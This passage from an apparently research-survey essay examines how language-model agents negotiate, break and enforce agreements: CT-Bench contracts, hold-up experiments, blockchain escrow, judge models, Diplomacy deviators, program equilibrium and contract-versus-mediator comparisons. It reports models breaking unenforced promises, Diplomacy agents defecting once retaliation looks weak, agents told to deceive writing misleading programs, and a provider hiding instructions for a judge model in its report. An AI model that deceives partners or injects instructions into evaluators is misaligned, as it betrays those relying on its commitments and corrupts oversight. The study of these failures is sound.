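The tile contracts in CT-Bench are easy to list because every term consists of a tile, a colour, a giver and a receiver. Most agreements contain something harder to list, but the catering negotiations of Sajja and Zimmermann show that fairly complex terms can still fit a structured record. Gemini 3.6 Flash translated each contract into prices, delivery quantities, a payment schedule and any of four types of fallback clause. A manual check found that it had translated every final agreement correctly. However, the agents had to state the core terms explicitly, and the software used the translation only for scoring. With nothing to carry out the terms, models broke them in 16% to 90% of games against partners that complied.

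*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to combine exact terms with terms that require judgement. In its example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the agency's agent to send a passport only to the consulate, and permits only hotels that rate at least 7 out of 10. Before each action, the agency's agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action stays within these limits.

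A formula can check the budget and the passport's recipient, but not whether a hotel is good. The parties therefore choose a model and a prompt when they sign, creating an "expert" whose rating counts as the truth. The system records the rating, so an agent that asks again about the same hotel and evidence gets the same answer. This expert answers one narrow question, whereas the judge in CT-Bench must rebuild the whole agreement from the conversation at each turn.

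To achieve such precision, the parties have to translate their intentions into formal language. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial task and that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms. They suggest reviewed templates for common matters such as payments and bookings. They develop the method for one agent under one contract, so it is not yet known whether two agents with opposed interests could negotiate such terms well.

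Agents can also use code without signing a joint contract. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each agent writes a Python program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before play begins. A program can then make its cooperation conditional on the other's. This leaves no shared text to interpret, but each side has to predict what the other's program will do, which may be harder than predicting the effect of a contract that lists tiles.

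### Who gains from the deal

On asymmetric boards, tile contracts mainly helped the weaker player. They raised P-Blue's average score by 68%, while P-Red, which could finish alone, did no better or worse than without a contract. Both players beat what they could have scored alone on only 6% of these boards with a contract, and on none without one.

The scoring explains much of this. If P-Red takes a six-move route of its own colour, it scores 70 alone. If it pays for *k* of P-Blue's moves and P-Blue pays for *j* of P-Red's, its score becomes 70 + 5(*j* − *k*), so P-Red gains only if P-Blue pays for more moves than it does. But on 49% of asymmetric boards, the players agreed to cover equal numbers of tiles. Such a deal, if carried out, raises P-Blue's score from 0 to as much as 70 and leaves P-Red's at 70. P-Red's instructions were to cooperate only if it strictly benefited, so it should have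 rejected those deals.

P-Red has to change its route to get a better deal. Its own route contains no blue tiles, so P-Blue has nothing useful to pay for except the green goal tile. If P-Red instead takes a route with two blue tiles, P-Blue can pay for both in return for P-Red paying for one of P-Blue's moves. P-Red then scores 75 and P-Blue 65, and both scores are higher than the players would get alone. To find this deal, a model has to plan the route and the contract together, and Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often failed to do so.

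The version with direct trades supports this explanation. A leftover chip is worth 5 points whatever its colour, so P-Red can trade one red chip for two blue ones and still take its usual route. Without any contract, both players beat their solo scores on 20% of asymmetric boards in this version, compared with none when they could only make promises. So the models could at least sometimes use a strong position when that didn't require a new route.

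### A high price for help that may not come

Points contracts remove the need for a new route. P-Red can ask for points in return for its help. The models often agreed on one-sided terms. Only one player was due to receive any points on 39% of asymmetric boards, and on 74% for the Qwen models.

In one published negotiation, P-Blue had no red chips. P-Red first asked for 20 points, then for 18. P-Blue offered 15 but said in the same message that it would accept 18, so P-Red repeated its demand for 18. If both had then taken shortest routes, P-Red would have scored 83 and P-Blue 57. P-Blue would still have done much better than if it had been stuck.

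But the points contract doesn't require P-Red to hand over the chip. P-Red gets the agreed points only if P-Blue finishes, and P-Blue can finish only if the two also make and keep a non-binding promise. In the main version of the game, GPT-4.1 accepted every points contract, but there was no asymmetric board on which both copies beat their solo scores. The share of all its games in which both copies finished rose only from 43% to 46%. P-Red stood to gain many points but mostly failed to give the help that would have earned them.

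The same weakness appears near the goal, where one player controls the tiles that the other must cross. There, the controlling player broke 30% of its promises without a contract and 21% with a points contract. If one chip is enough for the partner to finish, any payment above 5 points makes keeping the promise profitable, so a player that followed its incentives closely would have broken fewer. The tile contract works better for these models because the software moves the chip, so the transfer doesn't depend on a model's reasoning about its incentives.

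### First offers, ultimatums and hidden information

P-Red always opened the negotiation. In points contracts, it secured about 60% of the points even on boards where neither player had a stronger position, which suggests that speaking first is an advantage. Tile contracts stayed close to an even split. A points offer is a single number that a player can raise or lower, while an extra tile has value only if it lies on the player's route.

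Bargaining over prices shows a similar effect. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models haggled over a camera. A higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price, and the average price fell when the buyer made the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a much stronger bias in a simulated market, where the first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. But the assistants in that market were choosing between suppliers, and some took the first proposal without waiting to compare it with others, whereas a player in CT-Bench has only one possible partner.

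Wyse and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort the negotiating messages into ten tactics. Haiku appealed to fairness in 74% of its contracts, compared with 39% for the other models. The Llama models argued in only 17.5% of theirs that the other side depended on them, compared with 54% for the rest. In points contracts on asymmetric boards, P-Red gained an average of 7.4 points, net of what it offered, when it issued an ultimatum. Deadline pressure was associated with a gain of 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards, but usually with a loss on asymmetric ones.

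These figures don't prove that the tactics caused the gains. P-Red may have issued ultimatums mainly when P-Blue had no alternative and would have accepted a high price anyway. Randomly assigning the tactics would settle the question, but the models chose their own.

Wyse and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly in a separate experiment, where GPT-4.1 negotiated with each player's position, chips and best route either visible to both players or hidden from the other. On asymmetric boards, P-Red negotiated a net 5.1 points when it couldn't see how much P-Blue needed help and 12.9 when it could. Its net gain in tiles also rose, from 0.2 to 0.45, but that difference was not statistically significant. On mutually dependent boards, the players split tiles evenly in 95% of contracts when their states were hidden and 70% when they were visible, a difference that was also not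 statistically significant.

A weaker party therefore has a reason to hide how badly it needs a deal. Hiding this can make it harder to get good terms, because the players must know each other's routes to write a contract that covers the right tiles. An agent could name the tiles it wants without revealing that it has no other way to the goal, but on a board this small its partner could probably work that out.

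A model may also know that it has the upper hand and not act on it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave buyers and sellers strong or weak alternatives to a deal and different amounts of time pressure. The models used much the same tactics in every situation and even tended to concede more from a strong position, as o4-mini did as a buyer with the advantage. That would help explain the even tile deals on asymmetric boards, but the models in that study are also old.

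### Newer models and a single clause

Two current models did not show this restraint when the choice was simpler. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the hold-up problem, in which one party has to spend money before the other decides how much to pay. A P-Blue that has paid for its partner's moves and still needs a chip near the goal is in much the same position as the party that spends first.

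In the experiment, a seller can adapt a product for one buyer at a cost of $8,000. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but makes it no more useful to anyone else. If the parties haven't agreed on a price, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the money and then offer $1,000. The seller does best to accept, since it then loses $7,000 instead of $8,000. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the product, so both miss out on a possible gain.

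An option can prevent this if it lets the buyer purchase at $15,000 or not at all. The buyer will purchase only if the product is worth more than that, so the seller adapts it and earns $7,000. But if the buyer may also let the option lapse and offer its own price, it can offer $1,000 again, and the option no longer protects the seller.

The models followed this reasoning in every game. Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the firm option and in none of the 864 games that had no contract, a non-binding reference price or the renegotiable option. In an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, human sellers invested in 67.2% of pairs with a renegotiable option and 41.5% without a contract, although the theory predicts no investment in either case.

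Without the firm option, no seller adapted the product, so Yao and colleagues separately asked buyers what they would offer if a seller had. No buyer offered more than $1,000, even for a product worth $22,000. These buyers used their bargaining power much more aggressively than the agents in CT-Bench, who swapped tiles evenly.

The two studies differ in their tasks as well as in the age of their models. The buyer in the hold-up game names a final price, which takes far less planning than finding a new route across a board. The hold-up problem also appears in textbooks, so the models might have memorised the answer. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers so that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted product. Adapting it then only added to the seller's costs, and no seller did so. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change investment without a contract or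 under either option.

If agents based on such models negotiated over tiles, a weaker player could probably not rely on its partner to accept an even split. It would also have to read the terms closely. The two options named the same product and price, and differed only in whether the buyer could make a new offer after declining. When the buyer could, the share of sellers that invested fell from 100% to zero.

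## What makes the agreement binding

In the hold-up experiment, the firm option protected sellers because the rules of the game stopped the buyer from making a second offer. The game also enforces most of the other contracts described so far, since the software that runs it moves the points or chips. Two agents that deal with each other outside a benchmark have no such software unless they arrange for it. Their owners could go to court, but that costs too much for small deals.

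The agents could make an agreement binding by locking money in a program that pays it out automatically, or by letting a judge model decide who owes what. They could also punish breaches in later dealings, or show each other the code that will choose their actions.

### Escrow and automatic payment

In escrow, an outsider holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could deposit 1.5 points before choosing an action. The software would return a cooperator's deposit and give a defector's to the other player, which would have the same effect as the contract with *M* = 1.5. It would only need to observe each player's action.

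Agents can already make such deposits on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. Some blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and release it under fixed conditions. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for agents that hire each other on one such blockchain, Ethereum. The standard is still a draft. A job goes through these steps:

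1. The client creates the job and names an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The client and the provider agree on a price, and the client locks that amount in the smart contract.
3. The provider does the work and records a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of a file.
4. The evaluator either approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

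Once the money is locked, the client can't withdraw it on its own before the deadline, so the provider can start work without fearing that the client will refuse to pay. But the smart contract cannot assess the work's quality, because the fingerprint only identifies the file, so the evaluator decides whether it pays. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and the standard provides no appeal.

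The standard lets the client act as its own evaluator if the parties don't want a third party. A selfish client could then reject good work, take the refund and keep any work it had already received. The evaluator can also be a program, such as one that checks a mathematical proof. The parties then don't have to trust anyone's opinion, but this is only possible for work that a program can check.

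The sample code published with the standard requires the parties to trust more people. An administrator can replace the code that holds the money and raise the fees to the full amount of the payment. The evaluator earns a fee only for approvals, which gives the evaluator a reason to side with the provider. The client can attach an administrator-approved program to the job, and that program can block the evaluator's approval until the deadline passes and the money goes back to the client.

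The sample code also omits the written standard's requirement that the client state the price it expects when paying, which prevents anyone from changing the price at the last moment. A finished system may correct these faults in the draft, but an agent that negotiates good terms can still lose money through faults in code that wasn't part of the negotiation.

Payment systems for ordinary shopping solve a different problem. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google developed with partners, a user signs a "mandate" that either approves one purchase or sets limits within which an agent may buy on its own. The merchant and the payment companies must check each purchase against the mandate using ordinary code rather than a language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

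Signed mandates and receipts make it hard for anyone to later deny what they authorised, but they don't show whether the parcel arrived or what was in it. The specification also doesn't cover how to resolve a dispute or how one shopping agent could delegate a purchase to another. A proposed extension, *draft-stone-vcap-ap2-binding-00*, would connect AP2 to an escrow that pays after verified delivery, on the grounds that AP2 doesn't define what confirms a delivery. AP2 currently does more to protect users from their own agents than to protect two bargaining agents from each other.

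### Rulings by a judge model

A language model can read a report or a conversation and judge questions that a simple program can't check, such as whether a translation is accurate. It needs both the agreement's terms and the evidence, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Errors make a contract more expensive to enforce. Suppose the judge recognises a defection in the prisoner's dilemma with probability *p* and mistakes cooperation for defection with probability *q*. Whoever the judge labels a defector pays *M* to the other player. Defecting gains 1 point, as before, and raises the expected payment from *qM* to *pM*. Cooperation is therefore dominant only if

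(*p* − *q*)*M* > 1.

With a perfect judge, *M* must exceed 1. If the judge is right 90% of the time in both cases, *M* must exceed 1.25. If it is right only 60% of the time, *M* must exceed 5, so an honest player risks losing more than 5 points to a mistake. If the judge guesses at random, no value of *M* can support cooperation.

The CT-Bench judge seldom approved a move wrongly, but it only had to decide whether a conversation covered a particular tile. Judging the quality of work leaves more room for disagreement. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8183*, a developer gave an unverified account of one test in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek evaluated the same piece of work. Two confirmed it and one found the evidence insufficient. The score of 0.667 was below the developer's threshold, so the system rejected the work. With a threshold of 0.6, it would have accepted the work on the same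 evaluations.

Suppose each of three judges independently makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If all three must approve, they reject good work 27% of the time and approve bad work 0.1% of the time. If two approvals are enough, both error rates are 2.8%. A strict rule therefore favours the client and a lenient one favours the provider, so the parties need to agree on the rule in advance. Models are unlikely to make independent errors, though, because similar training can lead them to make the same mistakes.

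The parties also write much of what the judge reads. A provider could pad its report with persuasive claims or hide instructions to the judge in it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest agreeing on the model and the prompt at signing, which stops either side from choosing a more favorable judge later. But this doesn't protect against deliberately misleading evidence, and both sides still have to trust whoever runs the model.

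### Punishment by the parties

Parties that expect to deal with each other again can enforce an agreement without an outsider. Suppose that after one defection in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect from then on. The defector gets 3 points instead of 2 in the first round of defection, but 1 instead of 2 in every later round, so defecting raises the player's expected total only if the expected number of later rounds is less than one. If the game continues after each round with probability *δ*, that number is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation when *δ* is at least one half.

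A known last round undermines the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so selfish players defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied broken agreements in a much richer game, the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. A unit often needs support from another player's unit to advance, so players make alliances before each turn. All players then move at once, and the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises.

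The agents were not language models. Their neural networks had learned from human games and then from trial and error, and Kramár and colleagues added methods for negotiating. Every contract was between two players, covered only the next turn and restricted the moves each could make. The researchers tested two kinds:

- **Peace contracts.** Neither player may attack the other's units or move into its supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The contract applies if both players propose it.
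- **Full-move contracts.** Each player may propose to every other player a complete set of moves for the two of them. Each then picks one of the proposals that involve it, and two players have a deal if they pick the same one.

To evaluate a deal, an agent simulated the next turn with and without it. It looked for deals that balanced both sides' gains, using the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. When agreements were binding, full-move contracts let negotiating agents win up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones, and peace contracts up to 1.56 times as often.

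The researchers then made the agreements non-binding and introduced agents that could break them, followed by agents that responded when others did.

| Agent | What it does after agreeing to a contract |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always keeps to the contract |
| Simple Deviator | Chooses its moves as if there were no contract |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will comply and looks for the move that best exploits this |
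| Binary Negotiator | Complies, but makes no more deals with a player that has broken one |
| Sanctioning Agent | Complies, but works against a player that has broken a deal |
| Learned Deviator | Complies until breaking a deal looks profitable and retaliation looks weak |

Both simple and conditional deviators clearly beat the Baseline Negotiators, and the conditional ones won two to three times as often. The Simple Deviator had a large advantage even though it made no attempt to exploit its partner's promise.

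Refusing further deals reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but sanctions worked better. A Sanctioning Agent normally chooses moves that raise its own chance of winning, *Vᵢ*. After player *j* breaks a contract, the agent maximises *Vᵢ* − *αVⱼ* for the rest of the game, where *Vⱼ* is the offender's chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues set *α* to 1, so the agent gave equal weight to raising its own chance and lowering the offender's. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

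Those deviators broke a contract whenever they saw even a slight advantage, so they provoked retaliation early. The Learned Deviator was more careful, tracking both how much it could gain immediately and how strongly the others could still retaliate. The researchers tuned its thresholds for both against six Sanctioning Agents. It then honoured 99.8% of its contracts under the peace protocol and 99.7% under the other protocol.

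It still won slightly more often than a Sanctioning Agent, by 1.7% with peace contracts and 1.0% with full-move contracts. With peace contracts, it first broke a contract on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, while an average player wins one game in seven. Most of that difference is probably because it waited to break contracts until it was strong and its opponents were weak. Its strategy had only two adjustable thresholds, so a more flexible deviator might gain more.

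Punishment was easy to target because every agent could see the others' moves and compare them with the contract. In many real agreements, a party can't tell whether its partner cheated or had bad luck. Sanctioning Agents also give up some of their own chances in order to harm an offender, so each would gain by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of such agents as only near an equilibrium, and expect that agents that keep learning could slowly abandon either their promises or their sanctions.

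Agents that meet only once can't punish each other directly, but they could warn others. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes public registries that give agents lasting identities and let clients leave feedback on agents they have hired. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's adoption as rapid, though nobody had studied it empirically before that paper.

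Under the August 2025 draft, a rating may include proof of payment but doesn't have to, so an agent could set up several clients to give it good ratings. A bad reputation is also a weak threat if the owner can discard the agent and start another, a point Wyse and colleagues make about AI agents in general.

### Why Schiavone's agents kept their word

The agents largely kept to Schiavone's contracts, even though the contracts had no escrow or judge and nobody carried out an agreed punishment. Every game lasted ten rounds, so the agents may have complied because each expected the other to retaliate if it defected.

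Repetition alone didn't produce cooperation in the standard model, which defected throughout when it had no contract. The contract may have helped by leading each player to expect cooperation, which the threat of retaliation could then have sustained. On this account, that threat makes the agreement binding, and the text only directs the players to one of several ways of playing the repeated game.

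However, fear of retaliation can't explain why the players in the prisoner's dilemma also cooperated in the last round, if they knew it was the last. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have treated the contract in its input as an instruction, or it may not have noticed that the end of the game made defection safe.

Studies of other models suggest that a written promise alone does little to bind a model. In the single-play games of Shi and colleagues, models often took actions other than the ones they had announced. Models also often broke unenforced terms in the catering contracts of Sajja and Zimmermann. These studies used different tasks and newer models, so they don't show what Schiavone's agents would have done in a single round.

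That would be easy to test by giving the same agents the same contract for one round of play, a condition Schiavone does not report. If they defected, repetition was probably why they had kept the agreement. If they still cooperated, the wording or the models' habits would be a better explanation.

### Showing the program

A player can also make its promise credible by handing its decision to a program that the other player can inspect. In Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, players submit programs instead of actions, and each program can read the text of the others. For the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this one:

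`if other_program == my_program: cooperate; else: defect`

The table shows what happens if one player submits this program and the other chooses among three.

| Other player's program | Action of the matching program | Payoff to its owner | Payoff to the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

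The other player does best by submitting the same program, because it defects against any different program, which then earns at most 1. Two copies are therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The punishment happens within a single round, so the players don't have to meet again, and it requires no transfer of points.

Tennenholtz extends the result to other games and larger groups. Everyone submits a program that contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If one player submits something else, all the other programs carry out that player's punishment. This can support any outcome the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

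The players still need to agree on a program, because two "always defect" programs also form an equilibrium. They must submit exactly the same text. If one player renames a variable, the comparison fails and both defect, although the two programs would otherwise behave identically.

Later work relaxes the condition. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use mathematical logic to build programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will too, even if their texts differ. A program could also run the other program and copy its decision, but two programs that keep running each other never finish. One remedy is to give each program a small probability of cooperating without running the other, which eventually ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs of this kind can't reach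 all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

Nobody can read a language model's billions of parameters this way, but a model can write a short program and let it play. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after they replaced all the meaningful names in the code with random ones. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

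These scores are good, but roughly one answer in eight was wrong, which is a lot if a deal depends on the answer. The test was also easier than the real task, in which an agent needs to know what the other program will do against its own. A program that always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still exploit a more complicated partner.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Each program received the opponent's code and played for ten rounds. The models then saw the results and the code and wrote new programs, repeating this cycle for a total of ten cycles. They were given one of three goals: to maximise their own payoff, to do so without deceiving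 or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where it helped.

Agents with the deceptive goal tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading programs with any frequency, but they gained little from it. Deceptive and purely selfish agents both took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents, which protected themselves by writing countermeasures to the opponent's previous program.

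The programs used the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many settled on versions of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. So much of the cooperation probably depended on retaliation over ten rounds, as in any repeated game, and not on the programs' ability to inspect each other. A version with a single round per program would show how much cooperation these models can achieve through inspection alone.

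The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, purely selfish agents took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. These results come from two-player games in which one model wrote all the programs, with ten runs per pairing. Tit for tat is well known, so Kimi K2 may have reproduced it from its training data.

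Outside a test, the players would have to know that the program they read is the one that acts, and that its owner can't replace or overrule it afterwards. One technical answer, included in *ERC-8004* by De Rossi and colleagues, is a registry that can record evidence from secure hardware about the code an agent is running. The other party then has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer instead of the agent, and would also need to know that the owner has no second agent free to act differently.

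### Whether the enforcer is a third party

One could argue that agents still rely on a third party if they need an escrow program, a judge or a trusted computer, though one that acts at the end of the deal rather than during the negotiation.

The usual reply is that an enforcer can be far more limited than a mediator. A mediator that acts for the players needs a rule for choosing actions in their particular game. A program that forfeits a deposit when a certain event appears on a ledger doesn't choose anyone's action or need to know the payoffs or the parties' goals. The same program could serve two fishing boats, two flat owners or a client and a translator. Tennenholtz acknowledges that one might view the computer in program equilibrium as a mediator. But the computer only runs what the players wrote, and need not have the authority to carry out the actions their programs select.

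This reply works for enforcers without discretion, but less well for the evaluator in ERC-8183, which decides whether the provider gets paid, though it doesn't do the provider's work. A provider that knows this will do whatever satisfies the evaluator, even if the contract asks for something else. On a $1,000 job, the client could also offer the evaluator almost $1,000 to reject good work, and the provider could offer as much to have bad work approved.

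Crapis and colleagues recommend that evaluators of valuable jobs have a reputation to protect or put down a deposit of their own. This discourages bribery only if the evaluator stands to lose more than either side would pay as a bribe. But some person or program would then have to decide whether the evaluator had ruled dishonestly, and the parties would have to trust that judge too. Agents can avoid the need for trusted judges only by choosing terms that depend on facts a program can check, even if those facts capture less of what they want.

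## Contracts compared with mediators that act for the agents

An enforcer leaves each agent to choose its own action, whereas a mediator chooses for any agent that lets it. The managing agent who offered to pay both owners' shares of a roof repair is an example of a mediator.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) formally defined this kind of mediator in *Strong mediated equilibrium*. A mediator consists of the messages that each player may send it and a rule that fixes, for every group of players who might send a message, the actions the mediator will take for that group. It can give different members different actions or choose at random. Players who send nothing act for themselves, and the mediator can't stop them.

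In the simplest version, agents can send the mediator only one message, "act for me". According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that this message is enough to reach any equilibrium that richer messages would allow. They also proved that in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff with everyone willing to delegate.

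### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator might publish a rule that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player can then cooperate, defect or delegate to the mediator.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
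| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player acts for itself, delegating earns as much as defecting, because the mediator then defects. If the other player delegates too, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, and the players don't have to transfer points to each other.

Once a contract with a payment of 1.5 points is in force, cooperation is strictly dominant. Even a player who is sure that the other will defect gets 1.5 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. With a mediator, the same player gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

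But the contract has to come into force first, and signing it is only weakly dominant. With either a contract or a mediator, a player who expects the other not to take part therefore gains nothing by signing or delegating. Players sign the contract before the game, so they know whether it is in force when they choose their actions. With a mediator, each player decides whether to delegate without knowing what the other has done.

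In some games, no mediator can make delegating even weakly dominant. In the trust game, the investor earns more by investing if the partner shares (10 points rather than 6) and more by holding back if the partner keeps everything (4 rather than 0). If only the investor delegates, the mediator has to choose the investor's action without seeing the partner's. Either choice earns the investor less than the other would against one of the partner's two actions, so delegating can leave the investor worse off than choosing for itself. The traveler's dilemma has the same problem, because a seller's best price depends on the other seller's price. Delegating can still be an equilibrium in both games, but a large enough contract payment can make cooperation dominant.

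### How CoopEval set up the comparison

Theory therefore slightly favours contracts, at least where agents can transfer payoffs to each other. Tewolde and colleagues tested both contracts and mediators on the same six models and four social dilemmas, in which they had measured almost no cooperation without help. Every combination of models played each game three times under each arrangement.

The players chose a mediator the same way they chose a contract, through proposals and an approval vote. Each proposal listed the action the mediator would take for the delegating players if one player delegated, if two did, and, in the public goods game, if three did. After the vote, each player chose either one of the game's ordinary actions or delegation to the winning mediator.

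In both cases, the vote served to coordinate the players' choices. Without it, players choosing among several nearly identical mediators might all want to delegate but pick different ones.

Both formats were restrictive. The mediator had to take the same action for everyone who delegated. This suits the prisoner's dilemma, but the best plan in Cash Grab has two players take while one waits. If all three had delegated, the mediator could only have taken for all of them or waited for all of them.

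A contract assigned a whole number to each action. If the number was positive, a player who chose that action received that many points, drawn equally from the other players. If it was negative, the player gave up that many points. The difference between two actions' numbers determined how much the contract favored one over the other. For example, a contract in the paper's sample prompts awards 18 points for cooperating and deducts 3 for defecting, which makes cooperation 21 points more attractive relative to defection.

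In the public goods game, any whole-number gap in the right direction is large enough.

The models also assigned a percentage to each action, and the software used these as probabilities to pick one at random. A model that assigned 95% to cooperation would defect about once in 20 games, and under a contract it would then incur the full penalty.

### The gap comes from one game

The average normalised payoff was 0.801 with contracts and 0.695 with mediators. The benchmark also tested two arrangements without any agreement. When the same players met repeatedly, they averaged 0.587. When they met new partners each round and could see those partners' past behaviour, they averaged 0.321 or 0.227, depending on how much history they saw.

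The lead of contracts over mediators looks quite different when one rescales the results for each game in the same way.

| Game | Contract | Mediator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.84 | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| Public goods game | 0.88 | 0.47 | +0.40 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.71 | 0.67 | +0.04 |
| Trust game | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.03 |

The public goods game accounts for about 94% of the overall gap. Over the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediators 0.77, and with only three repeats, the differences in those games could easily be due to chance. Mediators scored slightly higher in the trust game, even though a contract can make cooperation dominant there and a mediator can't, so dominance evidently had little effect on what these models did.

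The public goods game is also the only one with three players, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of group size.

### Why mediators did badly with three players

Tewolde and colleagues attribute the overall gap to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Contracts were easier for these models, since nearly all agents signed the winning contract and the best action was then easy to work out.

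That explanation is incomplete, because the two models did not earn less with mediators in every game. Their normalised payoff over the three two-player games averaged 0.48 with mediators and 0.47 with contracts. Qwen3-30B did far better with a mediator in the trust game (0.84 against 0.36), while GPT-4o did better with a contract in the prisoner's dilemma (0.61 against 0.31).

A failure to delegate does more damage in a group of three than in a pair. A sound mediator for the public goods game contributes only if all three players delegate, so if one stays out, it doesn't contribute for the other two. If each player delegates 80% of the time, two players both delegate in 64% of games, but all three players delegate in only 51%. Mistakes do less damage under a contract that everyone has signed, because one player's failure to contribute gives the others no reason to stop. If each player then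 contributes 80% of the time, a group of any size gets 80% of the possible gain.

But group size can't explain the full drop. If the 0.83 in the prisoner's dilemma came entirely from games in which both players delegated, each player would have delegated about 91% of the time. At that rate, three players would all delegate in 76% of games, and the public goods result would be near 0.76 instead of 0.47.

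Poor proposals probably account for some of the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, universal delegation was an equilibrium for 80% to 89% of the mediators the models proposed. The rate was about 22% lower in the public goods game, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often proposed mediators that failed.

A model could easily design a mediator that contributes when at least two players delegate, which rewards the third player for staying out. The outsider gets 2 points instead of 1.5, as with a contract that only two players sign. The mediator has to withhold the contributions of two willing players to make the third one join. Contracts leave less room for error here, and 94% of the contracts proposed for this game made contributing at least weakly dominant.

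GPT-5.2's payoffs fit this explanation. It is one of the stronger models in the benchmark, but with mediators it averaged only 0.43 in the public goods game, while Claude and the two versions of Gemini averaged about 0.66. GPT-5.2 took part in the vote in all of its games, so its groups were more likely to get one of its faulty mediators.

Giving every group the correct mediator would test the two explanations. If the models then did as well as with contracts, the problem was in the proposals. If they still did worse, the problem was in delegation. Repeating the test with four or five players would show how quickly the all-or-nothing rule stops working as groups grow.

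### Where the contract proposals fell short

Contracts had their own weakness in the trust game. Most models managed to propose a contract that made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time, while Claude did so 83% of the time. The payment gap has to exceed the 10 points that the partner gains by keeping everything. The investor gains at most 4 points by holding back, so a model in that role that considered only its own temptation would have set the gap far too low, although the paper doesn't say whether this was the mistake.

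In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant. The exceptions came from Qwen3-30B, whose contracts made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant. In this format, that happens only when the contract sets the gap at exactly 1 point, which leaves a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A gap of 2 points would have made cooperation dominant.

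The voting results are consistent with this. In most cases, the agents unanimously approved at least one proposal in 70% to 90% of games. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game, which are also the two cases where one arrangement did worse than the other because its terms were harder to write.

### What happens when successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also ran their population simulation with contracts and mediators. It uses replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. The simulated population starts with an equal share of each model. At every step, the method calculates what each model would earn on average against the current population and adjusts its share:

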